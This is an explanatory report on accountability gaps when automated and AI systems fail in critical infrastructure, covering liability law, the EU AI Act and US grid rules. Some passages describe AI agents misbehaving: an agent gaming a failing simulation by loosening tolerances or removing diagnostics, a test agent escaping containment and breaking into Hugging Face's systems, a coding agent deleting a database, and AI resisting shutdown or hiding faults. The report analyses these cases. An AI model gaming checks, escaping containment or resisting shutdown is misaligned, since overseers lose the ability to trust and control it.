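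In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why it can be hard to hold anyone responsible when a computer system fails, even one that doesn't learn. When many people contribute to a harm, each may have played too small a role, or known too little, to seem blameworthy. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming faults, missing hardware safeguards, cryptic error messages and the manufacturer's slow response to complaints all contributed. Nissenbaum adds that people accept bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let companies own software without being liable for it.

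Britain's flight planning failure in 2023 had several causes. The supplier had left out a check, two waypoints shared a code, and NATS, the air traffic control provider, was late to call the supplier. The official review showed that investigators can still find out how each one contributed. Having many causes mainly makes it hard to decide how much each party should pay.

Madeleine Elish (2019) describes cases in which people readily hold the wrong person responsible. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.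 Operators relied on the misleading light, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

The Tempe crash fits the idea less well, because the safety driver could have watched the road. But only the driver faced charges, even though Uber had designed a job that consisted mostly of watching a car drive itself, with the attention problems Mackworth found in the 1940s.

### The reply that there is no gap

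An organisation can be responsible for using a system even if it can't predict what the system will do, because somebody chose to install it, gave it permissions and decided how much testing was enough. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". On this view, an AI system can't bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate the system. A court can't hold an AI system responsible either, because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, the system lacks legal personhood, intent and capacity.

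The reply is convincing about who ought to answer. Many legal systems already make the owner of a dangerous animal pay for injuries, whether or not the owner could have predicted the bite. But the reply doesn't show that anyone can make the organisation answer. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes companies deflecting blame through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices, and quotes an AI engineer who finds it "difficult to point the finger at someone". Deflecting blame is easier when users think of an AI system as a person. A coding agent produced a message accepting blame for deleting PocketOS's database, but the startup couldn't collect any compensation from the agent.

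So accountability gaps could be common even if Matthias is wrong about a gap in moral responsibility. A company may clearly be at fault and still owe nothing, because of a contract, a statute or a lack of evidence.

### An agent with nothing to lose

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that even when an organisation pays in full for a failure, its AI agents lack a restraint that human employees have. An employee who is tempted to skip a safety check knows that they could lose their job or, in a serious case, their freedom. An AI agent has neither to lose. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off after a failure, but that prospect doesn't restrain it beforehand.

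DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could make the program finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a diagnostic, either of which might hide the real problem. A scientist could do the same but would have to worry about colleagues finding out. The threat of a lawsuit may make the laboratory set up the agent more carefully, but once the agent is running, only the controls around it can stop it from taking such a shortcut.

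In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Nobody had directed each action, but the agent was not the culprit, because OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore objects to describing the model as having gone "rogue".

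DeBardeleben thinks that giving an AI system a stake, such as an interest in continuing to run, could backfire because the system might then resist shutdown or conceal its faults. The paper instead recommends narrow permissions, reversible actions and a rule that whatever proposes an action must not be its only approver.

The difference matters most for agents that can choose among many shortcuts. Personal stakes do much less to prevent honest mistakes. Fear of dismissal wouldn't have helped AWS's engineers foresee that two programs would delete an address. It can also make people hide errors that others need to know about.

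### A wrong wind forecast: an invented case

The following case is invented. A forecasting company predicts that an EU country's wind farms will supply 4,000 MW at six o'clock on a winter evening, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 300 MW. The grid operator's dispatch software schedules power stations automatically and is set to have enough reserve in 99.9% of hours, so it multiplies 300 by 3.09 and keeps about 930 MW in reserve. The wind drops early, and the farms supply only 2,800 MW. Even with the reserve, the grid is 270 MW short. Its frequency falls, and relays disconnect a block of customers that includes a hospital. The hospital's backup generator fails to start, and a patient on a ventilator suffers brain damage.

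Nobody may have made a mistake with the forecast or the reserve. A 99.9% target leaves too little reserve for about nine hours a year even when everything works as designed. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a shortfall of 1,200 MW will occur by chance roughly once every three and a half years. An investigator trying to show that the forecasting was faulty would need thousands of earlier forecasts to check whether the errors were as small as the company claimed.

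The table shows a typical position for each organisation, though laws and contracts vary.

| Organisation | Whom it owes a duty | What it can usually exclude | Evidence it may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weather service, which supplies the starting data | The public in general | Most claims over a wrong forecast | Archived observations and analyses |
| Forecasting company | The grid operator, its customer | Any guarantee of accuracy, and losses above a cap | Past forecasts and the network that made them |
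| Maker of the dispatch software | The grid operator, and people whom a defect injures | The operator's losses above a cap, but not the patient's injury | Source code and test results |
| Grid operator | Its customers and its regulator | Many losses from power cuts | Dispatch logs, control-room recordings and relay data |
| Hospital | Its patients | Very little, if its negligence injures someone | Generator tests and medical records |

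The patient's easiest claim is probably against the hospital, which owed the clearest duty and should have tested its generator. The hospital may then struggle to recover the money from anyone else. It has no contract with the forecasting company, and if that company's contract with the grid operator caps its liability at a year's fees of, say, €200,000, even the grid operator can recover very little from it. Much like the human operators Elish describes, the hospital would then absorb liability for a failure that began elsewhere.

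Courts have sometimes deliberately limited who can sue over a system failure. During New York's 1977 blackout, Julius Strauss fell on the dark stairs of an apartment building. A jury in another case had found the power company, Con Edison, grossly negligent. But in 1985 the state's highest court ruled that the company owed Strauss no duty for the stairs, because the landlord was the customer for the building's shared areas. The judges feared that a duty to everyone in the city would create liability without practical limit.

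Evidence can also disappear. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents do, starts from the observation that rules about blame depend on somebody being able to reconstruct the event. In the invented case, five organisations hold different parts of the record. If the forecasting company has since retrained its network without keeping the old version or that evening's inputs, nobody can rerun the forecast.

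### Public forecasters

The patient would have little chance of winning a case against a public weather service in the United States. A 1946 law lets people sue the federal government for negligence but excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, as well as claims based on misrepresentation.

The leading case resembles the start of the invented one. In November 1980, a storm far worse than forecast struck fishing boats on Georges Bank, off New England, while the wind sensor on a government weather buoy there was out of order. Families of men who drowned sued, and a trial judge awarded them damages. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), an appeals court reversed the award because the Weather Service was entitled to decide how to maintain buoys and prepare forecasts. That distinction is debatable, since a failed buoy might seem to a sailor much like a failed lighthouse, and in 1955 the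 Supreme Court had let a tugboat company sue over a lighthouse whose light had gone out.

Forecasters are protected from lawsuits for good reason. If they had to pay damages for every missed storm but not for false alarms, they would issue more warnings, and people would learn to ignore the warnings. The protection also makes it easier to be candid, as the Weather Service was when it explained by email why it had issued no tornado watch for Riley County.

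Forecasters' legal protections vary. As an intergovernmental body, ECMWF has broad immunity from national courts. In Italy, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 over reassurances given before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 people. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later and cut the official's sentence from six years to two.

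Buying weather observations from companies, as NOAA now does, could widen the gap in accountability. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 doesn't make the government liable for its contractors' negligence, and a balloon company may owe no duty to a person it has never dealt with.

### Liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, will give people in Europe a stronger claim against software makers from 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date and extends the definition of a product to software, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists AI systems and software that runs as an online service among the products covered. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that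 an AI developer counts as a manufacturer.

Under these rules, the patient would have to prove that the dispatch software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the software's maker was careless. A court could order the maker to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the maker refused. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume a defect or a causal link that the patient had shown to be likely. A contract could not exclude the claim.

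The directive also addresses Matthias's argument fairly directly. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer may escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries can limit that defence.

The directive also has large gaps for infrastructure. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of personal data, so the hospital couldn't use it to recover its costs. A forecast may fall outside the directive because information isn't a product. But a live data feed can count as part of a product that needs it to work, as traffic data does for a navigation system. The forecasting company's liability could therefore depend on how closely the grid operator had integrated the forecast into the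 dispatch software. Software already on the market stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped both businesses and individuals bring claims that depend on fault. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it that autumn. Companies and hospitals still have to rely on their contracts and national negligence laws.

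### Delta, CrowdStrike and the passengers

A US lawsuit over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 is testing how much a business can recover. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025). CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the judge to reject the case or limit damages to the "single-digit millions" under Georgia law.

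ASIS International reports that Delta's claims against CrowdStrike include breach of contract, gross negligence and deceptive business practices. Gross negligence means a failure to take even slight care, and under Georgia law a contract generally can't excuse it. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue the gross negligence claim, along with a claim of computer trespass and a narrowed claim of fraud. The judge also cited a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

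The ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, because at that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations could succeed if true. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

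Passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. A federal court dismissed their suit in June 2025 because a law that deregulated airlines bars state-law claims related to airline services, even when the defendant is a software company (CrowdStrike, 2025). The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026 with a single word, "affirmed" (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). The passengers then asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

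Some passengers' claims against Delta itself are proceeding, including some that it unlawfully refused full refunds. A judge revived others in January 2026 (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). Like the hypothetical hospital, Delta dealt directly with the public, so it is easier to sue than the company whose software failed.

CrowdStrike's costs have been small compared with the damage from the outage. The company's *Commitments and Contingencies* note and its later filing put its legal and other expenses from the outage at about $196 million by April 2026, after insurance. The company described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and fully insured. The insurer Parametrix estimated in 2024 that the outage had cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, so CrowdStrike's expenses are less than 4% of that. The comparison excludes the discounts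 and extra products it gave customers. A full award to Delta would more than triple CrowdStrike's expenses.

CrowdStrike began releasing its updates in stages long before any court ruled on the outage, probably more to avoid losing customers than to avoid paying damages. But the threat of losing customers protects only people who can take their business elsewhere, and the stranded passengers had never been CrowdStrike's customers.

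## Rules on human control and the gaps between them

Damages can at best pay for harm that has already happened. Rules that apply before a failure could prevent it, but many require only that a person supervise the machine. Staff at Japan's weather agency were on duty in October 2026 and still had no chance to stop the false earthquake warning. A better test of a rule is whether it would have required someone able to intervene, and proof that they could. For decisions too fast for a person, such as disconnecting a faulty power line, the test is whether the rule would have required proof that an automatic safeguard works.

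### Which infrastructure the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, this means AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Weather forecasting, warehouses, share trading and satellites aren't on the high-risk list. Separate product laws cover AI in some equipment, including cars and aircraft.

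Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The company that supplies the system determines its purpose. Software intended only to improve efficiency, performance or convenience has no safety function.

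The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define the category narrowly. An AI system counts only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its user is an organisation that a national government has designated as critical. The table gives some of the draft's examples.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
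| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic without changing any signals |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Sensing pressure in water pipes | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdowns | Warning a grid control room of a coming outage |
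| Controlling cameras and drones that guard a power station | Forecasting electricity demand |

Systems that detect grid anomalies are hard to tell apart from systems that warn of outages. The European Commission reasons that an outage warning is only one of several safeguards and that an operator still makes the decision. Yet in the same draft it says that a supplier can't make a system low-risk simply by adding a person.

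The Commission also leaves out forecasts of short-term imbalances on the grid. It concedes that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability, but it considers the link to any harm too indirect. The forecasting network in the invented case of the injured hospital patient would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules. So would AI used only for cybersecurity. AI that managed internet addresses would probably fall outside them too, because losing an address damages no equipment.

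When classifying a system, the Commission would consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. That is reasonable if the backup works, but a company might point to one it has never tried. If its AI then fell outside the high-risk category, the Act wouldn't require the company to test the AI or the backup.

A supplier may not know whether its product is high-risk, because governments can keep the names of critical organisations secret. The Commission suggests that buyers ask for a compliant product without explaining why.

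The general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines won't be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The amended definition still covers components whose failure endangers people, so the court could include some systems that the Commission would leave out.

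### What the Act requires, and when

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't ban full automation. Where relevant, however, it requires built-in limits that the system can't override.

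The Act requires that a person be able to intervene in the systems it covers, but it requires less proof that this oversight works. Suppliers must test their systems and document the arrangements for oversight, but for infrastructure they generally assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. A supplier might show that a stop button halts a pump within two seconds, but nobody would have to show that an operator on a night shift would notice the fault and press the button before the pump burst a pipe.

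Voluntary technical standards may come closer to providing that kind of proof. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a 2024 ISO specification that addresses whether people can observe an AI system, take control of it in time, and verify beforehand that they can.

The July amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that supply or use AI originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate duty to assign competent supervisors to high-risk systems remains.

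After a serious incident, the supplier must report to a national authority, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days if someone dies and two if the incident causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" may exclude many disruptions. Spain and Portugal restored power within a day of the 2025 blackout, so the two-day limit might not apply to a similar failure caused by AI, though any deaths would still require a report. If an operator stops a dangerous command in time, the supplier generally doesn't have to report it, although such near misses are some of the best evidence of whether supervision works.

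The public will also see little of these systems, because suppliers must register high-risk infrastructure AI with national authorities rather than in the EU-wide database used for most other high-risk systems.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It said the main reasons were delays in preparing the technical standards that suppliers need and in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

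Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a whole model, including copies sold later. A private water company could install a control system in 2031 and face none of these duties if the supplier had sold the first unit by November 2027 and hadn't significantly changed its design since. Suppliers tend to update AI software often, so many exemptions may not last that long. But the rule gives suppliers a reason to delay improvements large enough to end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

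### Advice from American agencies

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Its most detailed official document on the subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines.

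The agencies advise operators to limit AI's direct control of such equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. They also recommend having a way to return every AI-run process to older automation or manual control, and deciding in advance what thresholds should trigger the switch. They say large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise that staff learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

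CISA and its partners also ask operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a tool checks a pump 10,000 times for every real fault, catches 99% of faults, and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. It would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. An operator who investigated them all would soon have good reason to stop, and the company would then have a person in the loop who no longer checked the alarms.

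The agencies give an invented example of a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets include a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs, and it requires false alarms to be rare. None of the targets measures whether staff can spot a wrong prediction. The agencies' advice, all of it voluntary, includes training, realistic tests of the AI and plans for its failure, but they set no standard for how well or how quickly a person must respond.

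The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing similar advice. In 2023 it published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of all kinds. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, announced a version for infrastructure, with practices for operators "to consider". They want AI systems to "degrade gracefully", losing some functions under stress without failing completely, and to alert supervisors when this happens. They also plan to cover old equipment and equipment spread over long distances. So far they have published only an outline, in which they ask industry for examples and problems.

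### Binding rules for the American grid

The US grid has much stricter rules, which grew out of a failure of supervision. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without alerting the operators. They didn't find out for more than an hour, while power lines failed one after another. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Reliability standards were voluntary then. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, and companies that break them can now be fined more than $1 million a day.

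Several of NERC's standards require evidence that people or safeguards can do their job.

| What companies must test or practise | How often |
|---|---|
| Whether control-room staff can do each of their critical tasks | At least once for each person, and again when a task changes |
| Running the grid for two hours without the main control centre | Every year |
| Training operators to restore the grid after a blackout | Every year |
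| Starting designated power stations without outside electricity | At least every three years |
| Whether protective relays work | Typically every 6 or 12 years, depending on the type |

These rules apply whether the equipment uses a neural network, hand-written code or no software at all. The yearly control-centre test comes especially close to the proof that the AI Act does not require, because the company must record how long the changeover took and show that the backup worked.

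None of the tests in the standards requires a company to plant a bad AI recommendation and see whether anyone catches it. Operators may not notice a subtly wrong forecast, even though they would notice the loss of a control centre. The standards also cover mainly large power stations and high-voltage lines, leaving most local networks to the states.

Other industries also have a mix of voluntary and binding rules. The international code for autonomous ships is voluntary until 2032, while US law already requires brokers to block orders above preset limits.

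### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require independent yearly audits from 2028.

These laws bind the companies that develop frontier models and put few if any duties on a utility or haulier that uses one. If a port gave an AI agent unrestricted access to its crane software, the developer might have to publish its own safety plan, but the port wouldn't have to show that anyone could stop the agent. The laws also don't cover the smaller, specialised models that forecast demand or look for faults, because these need far less computing power than frontier models.

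A 2025 Montana law requires organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy, though a written policy doesn't prove that anyone can carry it out.

### The Carnegie study

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is putting safeguards in place. The study, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December, compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since, and adding security to old equipment has proved harder than building it in.

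They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. So they want governments and companies to act now, before AI is so deeply built into these systems that changes become too expensive. They recommend applying the safety practices engineers already use for other new technology. Kolasky was more specific in an earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, calling for people to map the systems that AI depends on, strengthen them, and stress-test them so that one failure doesn't spread.

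Pendleton and colleagues' claim about the pace of adoption is plausible but hard to measure. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, puts the share of US infrastructure operators that have adopted AI at 60%. That figure doesn't distinguish a water company that uses AI to draft letters from one that lets it set chlorine levels. Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, but so far it mostly forecasts demand, ranks repairs and checks applications. Their argument about timing is stronger, because it is cheaper to design a manual control into a new plant than to add one later.

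Infrastructure increasingly uses AI, which in turn needs electricity, water and telecommunications. The American Security Project estimates that a medium-sized data centre uses about 110 million gallons of water a year for cooling, and that large ones can use 5 million gallons a day. If the water supply fails, the computers may have to shut down, including any that help to run the water system.

A backup can be much less useful than it appears if it depends on the same infrastructure as the main system. Suppose a control room's AI tool and the phones staff would use instead each fail on one day in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if half of each system's failures come from losing the same electricity supply, both will fail together about once every five and a half years. A company that tested each system separately would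 find both reliable and could easily miss the problem.

### Why new rules could make systems less safe

Rules can delay safer systems as well as dangerous ones. Suppose an AI tool that spots failing transformers would prevent three serious accidents a year, but has flaws that would cause one every two years. A safety review that corrects those flaws would prevent five accidents over ten years of use. The review is worthwhile if it delays the tool by one year, which allows three accidents, but does more harm than good if it takes two years, which allows six.

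Rules that apply only to AI can also favour older technology. A company might keep a less accurate rule-based alarm because replacing it with AI would bring new paperwork. In a related case, the European Union narrowed its definition of a safety component because the old wording could have put strict duties on systems that posed little danger.

The American Security Project adds that overlapping regulations slow data centre construction and concentrate the market in fewer companies, which makes each failure more serious. It wants faster permits and basic federal security requirements. However, its own report identifies a shortage of electricity as the main limit on construction, so removing rules might not add many data centres unless it also sped up the building of power stations.

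These are good arguments against long approvals and vague definitions, but weaker ones against a duty to test the fallback. A grid company can practise running without its control centre while it continues to adopt new software, so the test need not delay a better system. The test protects customers whether the software is old or new, though it takes staff time and could cause an outage if badly planned.

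### Five gaps that remain

The widest gap is in the rules for older automation. The EU AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The European Union does count some expert systems and optimisation software as AI, as well as neural networks. But hand-written code caused the false earthquake warning in Japan, the loss of AWS's address record, Knight Capital's unwanted trades and the failure of Britain's flight planning system. A law limited to AI would probably not have covered any of these four failures. CISA and its partners focus their advice on machine learning, though they note that operators can apply it to older automation too.

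Regulators could close much of this gap by basing rules on the task and the harm its failure could cause, regardless of the technology that performs it, as NERC does. They would need to set a sensible threshold so that the rules don't cover every thermostat.

Dependence between sectors is harder to regulate, because each regulator normally oversees only one of them. In Virginia, the power lines and the data centres each had reasonable protection settings, but the combination caused the trouble. The American Security Project reports that no federal body covers the link between water systems and the data centres they cool. US policy recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and data centres fall under several of them but are not a sector themselves. The think tank wants to make them the seventeenth and create a body to coordinate between sectors. Making data centres a sector would give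 one agency clear responsibility, but the agency would still need the power to order joint tests.

Europe has gone somewhat further with its 2022 directive on critical infrastructure, which requires many designated companies to assess how far they and other sectors depend on each other. The directive exempts digital infrastructure from this duty because separate cybersecurity rules apply there. A written assessment can also miss an interaction that nobody has thought of, so a joint exercise is a good follow-up.

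Regulators also have limited power over services that depend on equipment in other countries. A fault in Virginia can stop an app in Germany, but a German regulator can't simply order a drill in an American data centre. EU law partly addresses this in finance by letting supervisors inspect technology companies that many banks rely on. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 of these companies, including AWS. Hospitals and ports have no supervisor with quite the same power. When two satellites might collide, no binding international rule determines which one must move.

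War makes the question of responsibility more urgent. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what duties the US government has toward American-linked AI infrastructure abroad, or who is liable if an attack disrupts it.

Private suppliers of public data are a smaller gap today but could become a serious one. Under a 2021 policy of the World Meteorological Organization, governments share essential weather observations free of charge, but the policy doesn't bind a company with its own balloons. AI laws don't help either, since the company may not use AI to collect the data, and weather services aren't on the EU's high-risk infrastructure list. A public agency's main protection is its contract, which could require the supplier to give long notice before stopping, access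 to the raw readings, and enough help for the agency to start launching its own balloons again. CISA and its partners recommend similar terms for AI in industrial equipment, including a right to know which features use AI and to turn them off.

Many rules also assume a fallback without requiring anyone to test it. Some fallbacks do work. In November 2023, Iranian hackers broke into controllers at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the staff switched to manual operation. A larger or more automated system might not have had enough staff to do that.

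A regulator could require a drill with the automation switched off, the usual number of staff on shift, and a fault they don't know about beforehand. The company would record how long staff took to notice the problem and to regain control, and how much of the service they kept running. Where a live test would endanger customers, a simulator could replace part of it.

One drill a year is still weak evidence. Even after ten successful drills in a row, a company could say with 95% confidence only that its fallback would fail no more than about one time in four. Twenty companies with similar equipment could learn much faster by pooling their results. In three years they would have sixty drills, and if all succeeded, the upper limit would fall to about one failure in 20. Companies could report failures confidentially to the regulator, which could then warn others with the same equipment.
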